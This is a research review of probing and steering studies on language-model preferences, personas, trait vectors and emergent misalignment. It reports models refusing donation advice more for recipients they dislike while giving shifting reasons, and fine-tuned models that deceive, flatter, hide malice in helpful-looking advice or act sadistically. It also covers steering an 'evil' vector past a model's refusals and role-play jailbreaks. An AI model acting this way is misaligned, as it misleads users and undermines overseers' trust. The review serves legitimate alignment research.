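Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested whether three Claude models' behaviour matched their stated interests. They repeatedly asked each model what it would most like to talk about, then placed it in a text-based environment with four rooms of letters: one on its favourite subjects, one with coding problems, one with repetitive tasks and one with criticism. In some sessions the model could roam freely. In others, it either paid 20 coins to enter the favourite room and 2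 to enter the criticism room, or earned 2 coins for visiting the favourite room and 20 for visiting the criticism room. Stated interests and behaviour correlated reliably overall, but more clearly in some models and conditions than in others. The models' answers to a separate wellbeing questionnaire, however, changed when the researchers reworded the prompts without altering their meaning.

Results from economic games are more mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to elicitation questions and used those preferences to predict the outcome of each game's last round. Predicted and actual outcomes differed, and a failure to think ahead cannot explain this because a player in the last round has no later moves to plan for. The mismatch was most consistent for the money the model itself received,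 while it varied by game and model for the partner's money and for environmental outcomes.

In the donation study, Slama and colleagues asked the same five models which of two recipients a user should give money to. The resulting rankings correlated with the models' own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.91. Asking which recipient to support is similar to asking which one the model prefers. The researchers also note that the prompt acknowledged the decision was subjective, which may have allowed the models to rely on their own preferences.

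The same preferences predicted refusals. Models often declined to give donation advice, and the researchers counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. It took more attempts for less-preferred recipients, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. In three of the models, the stated reasons for refusing also changed. These models almost always explained refusals for the best-liked recipients by saying that giving is a personal decision, but did so in only 51% to 61% of refusals for the least-liked quarter. The pattern could arise because models are reluctant to help causes they dislike, or because they both rank controversial recipients low and avoid giving advice about them.

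Preferences had little effect on how well the models performed. Slama and colleagues told them that correct answers to reading-comprehension questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point, while one did slightly worse and two showed no reliable difference. On longer agentic tasks, in which a model has to take many steps on its own, Slama and colleagues found no effect. This fits Zhou and Ackerman's earlier finding that offering a preferred outcome does not improve a model's writing. These results are compatible with a shared direction for choosing, because a model can use such a direction to pick between tasks without using it to solve them, but they limit how much of the model's behaviour the direction could explain.

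### Testing one direction in two formats

Slama and colleagues, like Tagliabue and Dung, found these agreements by measuring only what the models wrote and did. Their results therefore do not show whether rankings, advice, refusals and movements between rooms depend on the activation direction that predicts choices.

Every utility probe transfers across prompt formats to a modest extent, because it uses activations from prompts with one option to predict choices made in prompts with two. In the experiments of Gilg and colleagues, the model reads the single task as an ordinary request, without being asked what it prefers. Its activations therefore contain information about its preferences before any question about them.

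Williams reports that Ren and colleagues also trained probes on 12 open-weight models. The probes correctly predicted 82.9% of the comparisons between conversations, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted directly to the choices. Ren and colleagues argue from this that the preferences are more than an artefact of the text the models produce. But the probes were trained and tested on comparisons. Applying them to the ratings from 1 to 7 without refitting would have tested whether the two formats share a direction.

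The closest thing to such a test is a steering experiment. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* steered Gemma along the direction fitted to its choices while it rated 200 tasks one at a time. In two of the three rating formats, steering at the token that opens the model's turn moved ratings steadily, and across the experiment they went from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good". Steering on the words of the task had no noticeable effect on ratings, though it did shift choices. The direction can therefore influence both ratings and choices, but perhaps through different mechanisms.

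Steering that made all of Gemma's answers more positive would also raise its ratings, whether or not the model normally uses the direction to produce them. The later paper illustrates this risk. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma and asked it to rate its willingness to do a task from 1 to 10, its answers ranged from 0 to 12. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) instead derived an axis from stated value judgements, and it also controlled choices in other kinds of task.

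A cleaner test would fit one probe to choices and another to ratings of the same tasks, then apply each to activations from the other format. The results would need a baseline because ratings and choices already correlate. If that correlation were 0.47, as in the wellbeing study, a choice probe whose scores correlated with ratings at 0.45 might only be predicting choices. The most informative tasks would be those on which the formats disagree, such as a task that the model often picks but rates poorly. If the choice probe's score for that task fell when the question changed from a choice to a rating, the direction would be tracking the evaluation that the model expresses in each format. If the score stayed high, the direction would be tracking choices, and the low rating would have to come from something else.

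## Transfer across the characters a model plays

The cheese prompts changed only one of the Assistant's tastes at a time, whereas a persona can change many at once. The strongest test of a preference direction is a persona that likes what the Assistant dislikes. Most characters share many tastes with the Assistant, so a direction that tracked only the Assistant's likes would still predict many of their choices. It would fail on a persona with reversed tastes, and the more closely it tracked the Assistant's likes, the worse its predictions would be.

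### Seven characters and a baseline

Gilg and colleagues wanted characters whose tastes differed from the Assistant's and from one another's, because success on several similar characters would provide little more evidence than success on one. They measured Gemma's choices on 500 tasks under 15 paragraph-long persona prompts and used the resulting utilities to pick six varied characters: a mathematician who loves proofs, a strategist who wants influence, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an evil character named Damien Kross who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They then fitted separate utilities for these six and the Assistant on the full set of 6,000 tasks.

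The utilities of the evil persona, Kross, correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146. This was the only negative correlation with the Assistant among the prompts, but it is far from −1. Kross and the Assistant disagree about harm, but their preferences are not opposite on everything. Among the tasks with the most precise utilities, Kross's favourites included replying to someone's remark about investing in renewable energy, while naming three types of renewable energy ranked near the bottom, perhaps because replying to an earnest remark leaves more room for cruelty.

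The correlation between two personas' utilities is the baseline for transfer. Suppose the Assistant's probe always outputs the Assistant's utilities, plus some error, whichever persona is active. If the errors have nothing to do with the evil persona's tastes, then

r(predictions, evil utilities) = r(predictions, Assistant utilities) × r(Assistant utilities, evil utilities).

The probe's accuracy on the Assistant is 0.867, so the baseline is 0.867 × (−0.146), or about −0.13. The observed correlation was +0.243. The Assistant's probe also beat the baseline for the other five personas.

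For the evil persona, the evidence for transfer is that the probe's correlation is positive, not just that it beats −0.146, since a probe that produced random numbers would score about zero and beat that too. The correlation is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities, and it could arise without any reversal. Suppose the evil persona shares the Assistant's preference for stories over spreadsheets and differs only about harm. A probe that stopped responding to harm under the evil prompt, but still scored stories highly, would correlate positively with the evil persona's choices. An earlier report from the same project found a correlation of −0.16 between the Assistant probe's predictions and the utilities of a prompted sadist, so success with cruel characters appears to depend on details of the prompt or the probe.

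### Harmful and benign tasks change places

For a more direct check, Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each one as a benign request on the same topic, so that only the harmfulness varied. They then inserted a reply that fulfilled the request, as though the model being tested had written it, and took the probe's score at the end of that reply. On average, the harmful versions scored 4.52 lower than the benign ones when Gemma played the Assistant and 1.15 higher when it played the evil persona.

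The researchers gave the same conversations to the text encoder, with a probe fitted to the same utilities. The encoder's gap went from −3.23 under the Assistant to −1.01 under the evil persona, so adding a description of a cruel man to the text was enough to remove about two-thirds of it. A shrinking gap is therefore weak evidence of anything evaluative. The change of sign is stronger evidence, because the encoder did not reproduce it. The Aura prompt narrowed the gap without reversing it, so not every persona prompt produces the change of sign.

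The reversal was clean only in Gemma, and only at the end of the model's own reply. At the end of the user's message, where Gilg and colleagues trained Gemma's probe, the evil prompt brought harmful and benign tasks closer but left the benign ones ahead. In Qwen, the same happened at both positions. One possible reason is that a model does not always play the villain its prompt describes. When the researchers asked Gemma under the evil prompt what makes a meaningful life, it answered that it was a harmless AI assistant and would not play the role. An inserted reply that carries out a harmful request makes it clearer which character is speaking.

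Political opinions gave a different pattern. Gilg and colleagues turned survey questions into first-person statements of liberal or conservative positions and again scored them in the model's own turn. In Qwen, changing the prompt from Democrat to Republican reversed which side scored higher. In Gemma, the Democrat prompt produced a large gap between the two sides and the Republican prompt almost none. Each model therefore reversed on only one of the two subjects, Gemma on harm and Qwen on politics.

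In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) suggest that a model's representations may themselves be relative to the persona, rather than the persona only filtering how the model expresses its own judgements. Their evidence is that the direction that responds to creative writing under the Assistant responds to phishing under the evil persona. Both also co-authored the preference study. The harm reversal in Gemma fits their suggestion well, but the partial changes elsewhere better fit a mixture, in which some of the score depends on the persona and some on the task.

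Like the cheese prompts, the evil prompt assigns preferences to the same character that makes the choice, so the reversal, too, could reflect either a value concept or an evaluative readout.

### Every persona's probe on every other persona

The Assistant might be a special case, since developers train models to play it by default. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a probe on each of the seven personas and applied it to activations from each of the others. In all 42 combinations, the probe's output correlated positively with the other persona's utilities, and the correlation exceeded the baseline for that pair. The average correlation was about 0.44 and changed little between layers 25 and 53.

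Transfer between two personas often depended on the direction. The median difference between the two directions of a pair, such as strategist to slacker and slacker to strategist, was 0.19, and for the evil persona and the mathematician it was 0.45. The contrarian's probe transferred best and the slacker's worst, even though they were respectively the least and most accurate on their own personas. A possible explanation is that the slacker's probe mostly detects how much work a task requires, which would predict the slacker's choices very well but hardly any other persona's. The contrarian has no such simple rule, so a probe for its choices may have to use something more general.

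Each probe's predictions also reflected its original persona's tastes when Gilg and colleagues applied it to a new persona. They measured this in the 30 combinations that did not involve the Assistant. The table shows what the predictions resembled.

| Utilities compared with the predictions | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Persona that supplied the probe's training data | 0.674 |
| Persona active during the test | 0.43 |
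| Assistant | 0.375 |

When a probe trained on the mathematician is applied to the strategist, its predictions generally match the mathematician's preferences more closely than the strategist's. To check that this was not just due to overlap between the two characters' preferences, Gilg and colleagues removed the part of the predictions that the active persona's utilities could explain. The remainder still correlated with the training persona's utilities at 0.672 and with the Assistant's at 0.293. The researchers conclude that the probes do not simply measure how good a task is in general. The gap between the two correlations supports this conclusion, because a measure of general goodness should not correlate so much more strongly with the training persona's utilities than with the Assistant's.

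The same data bear on the "shoggoth" view that every persona is a mask worn by one underlying agent. If that agent resembled the Assistant, every probe's predictions should retain traces of the Assistant's preferences. Gilg and colleagues looked for these traces after accounting for both the training persona and the active one. The Assistant's traces ranked second to the mathematician's and were statistically indistinguishable from Aura's and the strategist's, so the predictions showed no special pull towards the Assistant's preferences. The test could not detect an underlying agent unlike any of the seven personas, because it only compared the predictions with those personas' utilities.

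### How much of the direction the personas share

Gilg and colleagues' probes for different personas had an average cosine similarity of only 0.09, lower than one might expect if every persona used the same direction. The highest similarity was 0.31, between the mathematician and the strategist, and the slacker's probe was almost at right angles to all the others. The similarity between random directions would typically be within about 0.01 of zero, so 0.09 suggests a little overlap.

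Gilg and colleagues reply that a low cosine need not mean different predictions. If two entries in an activation are always equal, for example, a probe that uses only the first and another that uses only the second have a cosine of zero but identical predictions. In general, how closely two probes' predictions agree depends on

w₁ᵀΣw₂,

where Σ records how the entries of the activations vary together. The cosine leaves Σ out. For this reason they treat the successful transfer as the better evidence of sharing.

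The reply is correct but incomplete, because ridge regression limits the freedom it relies on. Ridge regression would split the weight evenly between two identical entries whichever persona supplied the data. When the researchers retrained the Assistant's probe without one of its sources of tasks, the cosine with the original never fell below 0.705. Those retrained probes shared most of their data with the original, so a somewhat lower cosine between personas is expected, but a fall to 0.09 probably reflects real differences in what the probes use. If the personas' preference representations overlapped only partly, one would expect moderate transfer with weakly aligned weights.

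The overlap between personas also includes more than one direction. Gilg and colleagues tested the first three directions from their repeated projections under 20 other prompts. The median correlation with the active persona's utilities was 0.58 for the first direction, the preference vector, and 0.55 for the second. The third correlated reasonably well for personas with positive tastes (about 0.50) but poorly when the prompt inverted the Assistant's preferences (about 0.16). They conclude that changing the persona affects at least two dimensions of the activations.

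The second direction worked across personas even though it had failed on unseen topics, so a direction can transfer to a new character and still depend on the topics of its training tasks. For example, it might respond to equations, and more strongly when the active character likes them. Passing the persona test on familiar topics therefore does not show that a direction represents preference in general. A stricter test would combine a new persona with a new topic, much as the cheese prompts did for single tastes.

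With the total held at 2,000 tasks, training on a mixture of personas raised the average correlation on personas left out of training from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. A probe fitted to several characters cannot rely as heavily on features that predict only one character's choices, so it may put more weight on features they share. But part of the rise could come from averaging the characters' tastes. The average tastes of four characters will usually resemble a fifth character's tastes more than any one character's do, which raises the baseline as well as the score.

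Gilg and colleagues now describe these results more cautiously. In the abstract that still appears in the listing for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they called the preference representation "largely shared across personas". In the abstract of their October 2026 revision, they write that "some preference information transfers across the prompted personas we test". The later wording fits the evidence better. It also limits the claim to personas set by a prompt, which matters because results have been much less consistent when a persona is trained into a model's weights.

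### Characters set by training

There is some reason to expect trained characters and the Assistant to share representations. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on stories about human characters can transfer those characters' traits to the Assistant. This is easier to explain if a model represents the Assistant with some of the same features it uses for people in fiction. The finding does not show that preferences are among the shared features.

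Gilg and colleagues tested this with 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to have particular characters, such as sarcastic, remorseful, mathematical or loving. They fitted utilities to each version's choices and applied a probe trained on the ordinary model. With the best of five layers chosen for each character, the probe beat the baseline for all 11, though choosing layers this way probably inflates the gains somewhat. One version had learned to hide malice in advice that looks helpful. Its utilities correlated with the ordinary model's at −0.14, and the probe's predictions correlated with them at 0.25, almost exactly the figures for the evil prompt on Gemma. None of the characters came from a persona prompt, so the transfer is harder to dismiss as an effect of the prompt's wording.

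On Qwen-3.5-122B, by contrast, probes did not transfer between the Assistant and a sadistic character. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be a sadist on 1,485 examples. Half were sadistic responses, and half came from models trained on bad medical and financial advice. Training on such advice can make a model malicious in general, which is called emergent misalignment. The sadist chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs, rarely refused, and was about as good at general knowledge and arithmetic as before. A probe trained on the sadist's own activations predicted its utilities at 0.71, so its preferences were linearly readable. But the Assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the Assistant's at +0.05.

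Gilg and colleagues contrast these numbers with the typical 0.4 to 0.7 for prompted personas. For a persona this cruel, the evil prompt's 0.243 is a fairer comparison, which narrows the gap but does not close it. They suggest that fine-tuning gave the sadist a preference structure at least partly distinct from the Assistant's. That may well be right, but the sadist was trained on Qwen, while the full set of transfer tests between prompted personas was on Gemma. In Qwen, an evil prompt had already failed to reverse the scores of harmful tasks. The researchers also raise the possibility that a smaller model has to fit its personas' preferences into a common space, while a larger one can keep them apart. Comparing a prompted sadist and a trained sadist on the same model would help separate these explanations.

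Evidence on a different direction suggests that the kind of training matters. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models historical personas such as Darwin and used linear probes to measure how strongly the models represented statements as true. They focused on claims now known to be false that the character would have believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light. They set the scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

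On Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning on answers written in character raised the scores of such claims by only 0.05, even though the model then identified itself as the character 98% of the time. The 11 Llama characters were produced with a more thorough method, which trains the model first on a short written constitution for the character and then on descriptions of itself. This method raised the scores by 0.124. Emergent misalignment had a larger effect, raising the scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. It also rotated the truth direction, so probes fitted before and after the training had a cosine similarity of about 0.58.

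This pattern fits the preference results. The Assistant's preference probe worked on the characters from constitutional training but failed on the sadist, half of whose training data came from emergently misaligned models. But a rotation of that size doesn't necessarily break a probe. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the old truth probe detected the effect of emergent misalignment at least as strongly as the new one. If the sadist's preference direction rotated by a similar amount, transfer should weaken but not vanish.

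How the weights change may matter as much as the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code in two ways. Low-rank adaptation, which confines the change in each weight matrix to a few dimensions, moved the activations towards a misaligned persona that the model could already represent, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. The 11 Llama characters were all trained with low-rank adaptation, which may have made it easier for them to reuse representations the model already had.

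Different models trained to play malicious characters can share internal representations. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) tested linear probes across all 30 ordered pairs of six fine-tuned models. Probes for harmful behaviour transferred well between models, and probes for the models' assessments of themselves transferred even better. Within each model, though, the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were almost at right angles and did not reliably predict each other. All six models were trained similarly, so the result shows that misaligned models can resemble one another, but not that they resemble the Assistant.

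### Directions that reverse within a conversation

A persona can also build up gradually from what the model has already said. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, using Gemma-3-27B, one of the two main models in the preference study. They trained probes to separate factual from non-factual answers, using the model's activations as it processed "Yes" or "No" in answer to a question. They trained another probe on questions about ethics.

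The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question wrongly. After a few exchanges, the factuality probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones, and the ethics direction reversed in the same way. This suggested that both probes had partly detected which answer the model was supposed to give. For the remaining experiments, the researchers therefore included opposite-day examples in the training data, to find a factuality direction that did not change when only the instructions did.

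That sturdier direction also reversed in two conversations, one in which the model discussed its own consciousness and another in which it spoke about the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. Questions on the subject of each conversation moved to the opposite side of the direction, while basic science questions mostly stayed where they were. The model's answers also changed. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% with no prior conversation to 0% afterwards, while its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 95%.

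Several variations suggest that role-play causes the change. When a script had two language models argue about whether they were conscious, the scores swung as Gemma took each side. A science-fiction story on a related theme changed them much less, so reading unusual claims is not enough to produce the full effect. Gemma was processing conversations written by another model, but repeating the consciousness conversation with Gemma's own replies gave similar results. Much of the change disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues ended the chakra conversation with an added exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

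These reversals make a factuality direction unreliable as a lie detector, because a falsehood that the current character endorses will look true. Gilg and colleagues, however, hoped to find a preference direction that follows the current character. Whether a reversal counts for or against a direction's label therefore depends on what the direction is supposed to track. The result can also depend on which role-play is tested. The factuality direction did not reverse during opposite day but did during the chakra conversation, so a preference vector that follows six prompted characters might behave differently with a seventh.

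The results are hard to fully reconcile with those of Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that prompting a historical persona barely changed the model's representation of truth. This may be because the model in the chakra conversation had apparently spent several turns making the relevant claims, whereas a model prompted to play Darwin had not yet said anything about the aether. Lampinen and colleagues also tested only a small number of conversations, and they measured factuality after the answer had appeared, so those measurements cannot show that the direction caused the answer.

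The effect of steering can reverse along with the projections. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a separate direction to activations just before the answer and steered the model along it. With no prior conversation, steering made the model say "yes" more often to questions about chakras, but after the chakra conversation it made the model say "no" more often. On the consciousness questions, steering had much the same effect with or without a prior conversation.

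Researchers usually extract vectors for character traits, such as assertiveness, from the default Assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that extracting them again under prompted personas gave materially different vectors for the same trait. The differences were consistent across traits and personas, and were associated with differences in how well the vectors worked for steering and how well probes detected the trait. A vector taken from the Assistant may therefore work less well as the model moves away from the Assistant, much as the preference probes do.

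## Directions for character traits and value dimensions

A preference ranks options, as when a model picks a poem over a spreadsheet. A trait describes how a model tends to respond across many requests, such as by flattering the user or making things up. A trait may or may not reflect a preference. For example, a model might praise every poem because it ranks a pleased user above an honest review, or because praise usually follows poems in its training data. A direction for flattery would carry information about the model's rankings only in the first case.

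Values such as security or benevolence are closer to preferences than traits are, since one value can explain many rankings. But researchers usually find directions for values and traits in the same way, by comparing texts that do and don't express them. Different traits or values may have a common component, so these directions are a second place to look for a shared representation.

### Extracting a trait vector

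*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual method, and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied it to 53 traits, using 40 questions per trait that give the model an opportunity to show it. The model answers the questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions not to. At a chosen layer, the researchers average the residual stream over the tokens of each response, average the results over all responses given under each kind of instruction, and subtract the average without the trait from the average with it. This applies the difference-in-means recipe to text the model has written, whereas a preference vector comes from activations recorded before the model replies.

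Zeng and colleagues tested the vectors by adding them at increasing strengths while two models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, answered questions. They also had gpt-oss-20b score each trait's presence in all the answers, including its own, from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points from it, steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10, and intractable if it started below 70 and barely changed or if the method produced no usable vector. Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural ones and one intractable one. Excluding "evil", the larger gpt-oss-20b had 18 steerable traits, 29 natural ones and five intractable ones. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Steering most affected exaggerated styles, including hyperbole and flattery.

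Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mostly brings out departures from a model's defaults. This is partly an effect of the scale, because a trait that already scores 95 can gain only five more points. They also did not compare the vectors with random ones of the same length, so some of the gains may come from disturbing the model in general.

For "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples the method needs. The researchers therefore extracted the vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original. The average evil score rose as high as 61.6, though it varied widely between answers. Some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning, which flagged that it was heading towards harmful content and changed course. A direction can therefore transfer between a model and its fine-tuned relative even when the original model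 refuses to produce the behaviour needed to extract it.

Trait vectors often interfere with each other when combined. Zeng and colleagues added two at once in Qwen3-8B, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. Both traits came through in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and in the other 40 each trait lost more than 20 points compared with steering it alone. All 40 of these pairs combined two steerable traits. Both vectors were added at full strength, so together they may simply have pushed the network too far from its normal range.

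### The Assistant axis and a shared axis for harmful characters

Lu and colleagues extended the method from single traits to whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and collected up to 1,200 answers for each role. They then averaged the activations for each role and used principal component analysis to find the main ways the roles differed. The first component ordered the roles almost identically in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Reviewers and consultants were near one end, and bards and ghosts were near the other. The models' ordinary Assistant character was almost at the reviewers' end. Later components were less similar across models.

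The Assistant axis itself is the average activation of the ordinary Assistant minus the average over the other roles. Lu and colleagues used it to limit how far a model could drift from its default character, with a rule they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

The rule raises the projection of h onto the axis v to the threshold τ only when it is below τ. Capping at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. The models also drifted along the axis in ordinary conversations. Coding and writing kept them near the Assistant end, while emotional conversations and discussions of AI self-awareness moved them away. The latest user message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis.

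This axis measures resemblance to the default Assistant character, which developers have trained to be harmless. Models that had moved away from the Assistant more often complied with a harmful request afterwards (the correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52), but the axis is not a scale from good to bad. An angel and a demon lie about equally far from the Assistant, even though the demon role led to more harmful answers. Because the axis places characters with opposite values at nearly the same point, it differs from a preference vector that follows the active persona's tastes.

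In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) looked for a component common to several harmful characters. They had small Llama models play one set of deceptive and honest roles, such as a spin doctor and a fact-checker, and a second set of flatterers and blunt critics. In each set, the first principal component of the roles' activations cleanly separated the harmful characters from the harmless ones.

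They then trained probes to detect deception or flattery in one dataset and tested them on others, using ten datasets in all. An ordinary probe can use any of the thousands of numbers in an activation, but these probes received only the projections onto the first three components of the role activations. They usually did better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar datasets and sometimes worse on the dataset they were trained on, as one would expect if the restriction removed features specific to one dataset. When Mahadik and Skapars built the components from deceivers and flatterers together, transfer between the two behaviours also improved, most where ordinary probes had failed.

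The models' representations of deception and flattery therefore share a component, but it may be quite specific. Flattery usually involves saying things one doesn't believe, so the shared component could represent insincerity without representing anything as good or bad. The flattery datasets also fell into two groups, and ordinary probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them, so even one trait may not have a single direction.

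### Do different kinds of bad training lead to the same place?

Emergent misalignment is a stronger test of whether representations are shared, because nobody tells the model which character to play. If copies of a model trained on different narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice and insecure code, all become malicious through the same internal change, the model presumably had a general representation of bad character or conduct that each dataset could strengthen.

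In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal changes behind misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o after harmful fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They identified features that became more active after the fine-tuning, then tested each one by steering with it. The feature that controlled misalignment most effectively responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. In the main comparison, the increase in its activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. It also gave early warning of misalignment, rising when only 5% of the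 training data was bad and the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported a similar convergence in 2025. They subtracted average activations to obtain a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model, and the directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that these models all began as the same released model. The finding therefore shows that several updates to one starting point converge, but not that independently trained models would.

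The convergence may extend to the parts of the network that produce the behaviour. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical, financial or sports advice. They then ranked 368 attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, by how far each moved the original model towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. The researchers next replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the original model's output:

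| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The outputs of the three common heads were also partly interchangeable. Inserting one misaligned model's outputs into another recovered between 59% and 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned replies. However, Haseeb and Tahir used only nine test prompts, and the medical model had written all the replies in the transfer test. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) provides similar evidence using a different method. Deleting weights linked to misalignment in one domain, before any harmful fine-tuning, made fine-tuning on another domain less likely to cause broad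 misalignment.

Much of this agreement comes from the similarity of the datasets, since all three of Haseeb and Tahir's consist of bad advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared advice with code. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions averaged −0.04. The difference seems to come largely from the format of the data. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code with the same content, the new direction in a Qwen model had a similarity of only 0.46 with the old one. The direction from a dataset of unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, had a similarity of 0.80 with the medical direction when the data was written as chat and −0.12 when it was written as code.

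Directions with a low cosine similarity could still share a function, but an intervention also gave evidence against this. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.28%.

These results do not necessarily contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who found the toxic persona feature in models trained on code as well as on advice. A misalignment direction is the average difference between two sets of responses, so it also includes differences in format and style. If those differences are large, two such directions could share a small toxic component and still be nearly orthogonal. GPT-4o may also differ from Olmo. Either way, the evidence for a shared feature is stronger than the evidence for a single misalignment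 direction that works for every dataset.

Harmful fine-tuning does not seem to swap one character for another either. A fully general bad character should be about as bad on prompts far from its training data as on prompts close to it. Li and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning affected some prompts far more than others, depending on how close a prompt's activations in the original model were to those of the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73. When they simply told models to be evil, distance had no consistent relationship with malice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) likewise reports that activations recorded before fine-tuning can predict which prompts will later draw misaligned answers.

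The resulting behaviour varies too. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery. The standard misalignment score, based on eight open-ended questions, had a correlation of 0.84 with the overall amount of change. But among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. The largest difference within a pair was typically four times what sampling noise would produce. A common factor plus effects specific to each dataset would fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern inside GPT-4o, where each dataset activated its own mix of features besides the toxic one.

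Researchers don't yet agree on why the effects of narrow training spread so far. Domingues and colleagues describe three competing explanations: fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona, the model infers the intent implied by the data, or the training process favours broad solutions. Researchers have supported each explanation with different models and datasets, so the three are hard to compare. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *An Emergent Mirage* that misalignment and its reversal are highly sensitive to superficial properties of the data. For instance, much of the apparent speed of recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length. Some internal changes that earlier work had linked to misalignment also did not consistently track the models' behaviour.

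### Do value directions form a circle?

Psychological theories of how human values relate to one another give researchers a pattern to look for in activations. Shalom Schwartz's theory arranges basic values around a circle, where neighbours such as benevolence and universalism are compatible and opposing values such as self-direction and conformity conflict.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) checked in *Steering Geometry* whether steering vectors for 20 values follow this arrangement. If the values are evenly spaced, neighbours are 18° apart, so the predicted similarity between two values k steps apart is cos(k × 18°), which is 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. The researchers extracted a vector for each value by comparing answers that express it with neutral answers, subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each, and measured the cosine similarity of every pair.

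In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation between measured and predicted similarities was 0.46 for difference-in-means vectors, 0.51 for a variant that used a sparse autoencoder, and 0.22 for raw activations. The vectors therefore reproduce the circle only roughly, and even the best ones account for only about a quarter of the variation in rank. The match improved with model size within the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3 families. It weakened after post-training, when the correlations for the two types of vector in Qwen fell to 0.24 and 0.33.

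Other methods directly optimise a vector to make the model choose answers expressing the value. These vectors steered about as well, but showed no reliable correlation with the circle (0.03 to 0.12). A vector can therefore steer a model towards benevolent answers without representing benevolence in any richer sense. When Abootorabi and colleagues tested the effects on other values, steering with vectors that fitted the circle tended to make compatible values more influential and opposing ones less so. The effects of the optimised vectors were harder to predict.

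The same contrast appeared for moral foundations theory, which puts care and equality in one group of moral concerns and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity in the other. Vectors from activation differences were more similar within groups than between them, though only by 0.04 to 0.10 in cosine similarity. This is a weaker test than the circle because the theory has just two groups.

A circle in activation space could reflect the meaning of the text rather than the model's own values. People write about kindness to friends and concern for humanity in related terms, so a model that learned this would place the two close together whatever its own preferences. Abootorabi and colleagues found the same contrast between methods after paraphrasing every question and answer, so exact wording is unlikely to explain it. But paraphrasing preserves meaning, so the result is as consistent with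 the model representing what values mean as with it representing what it prefers.

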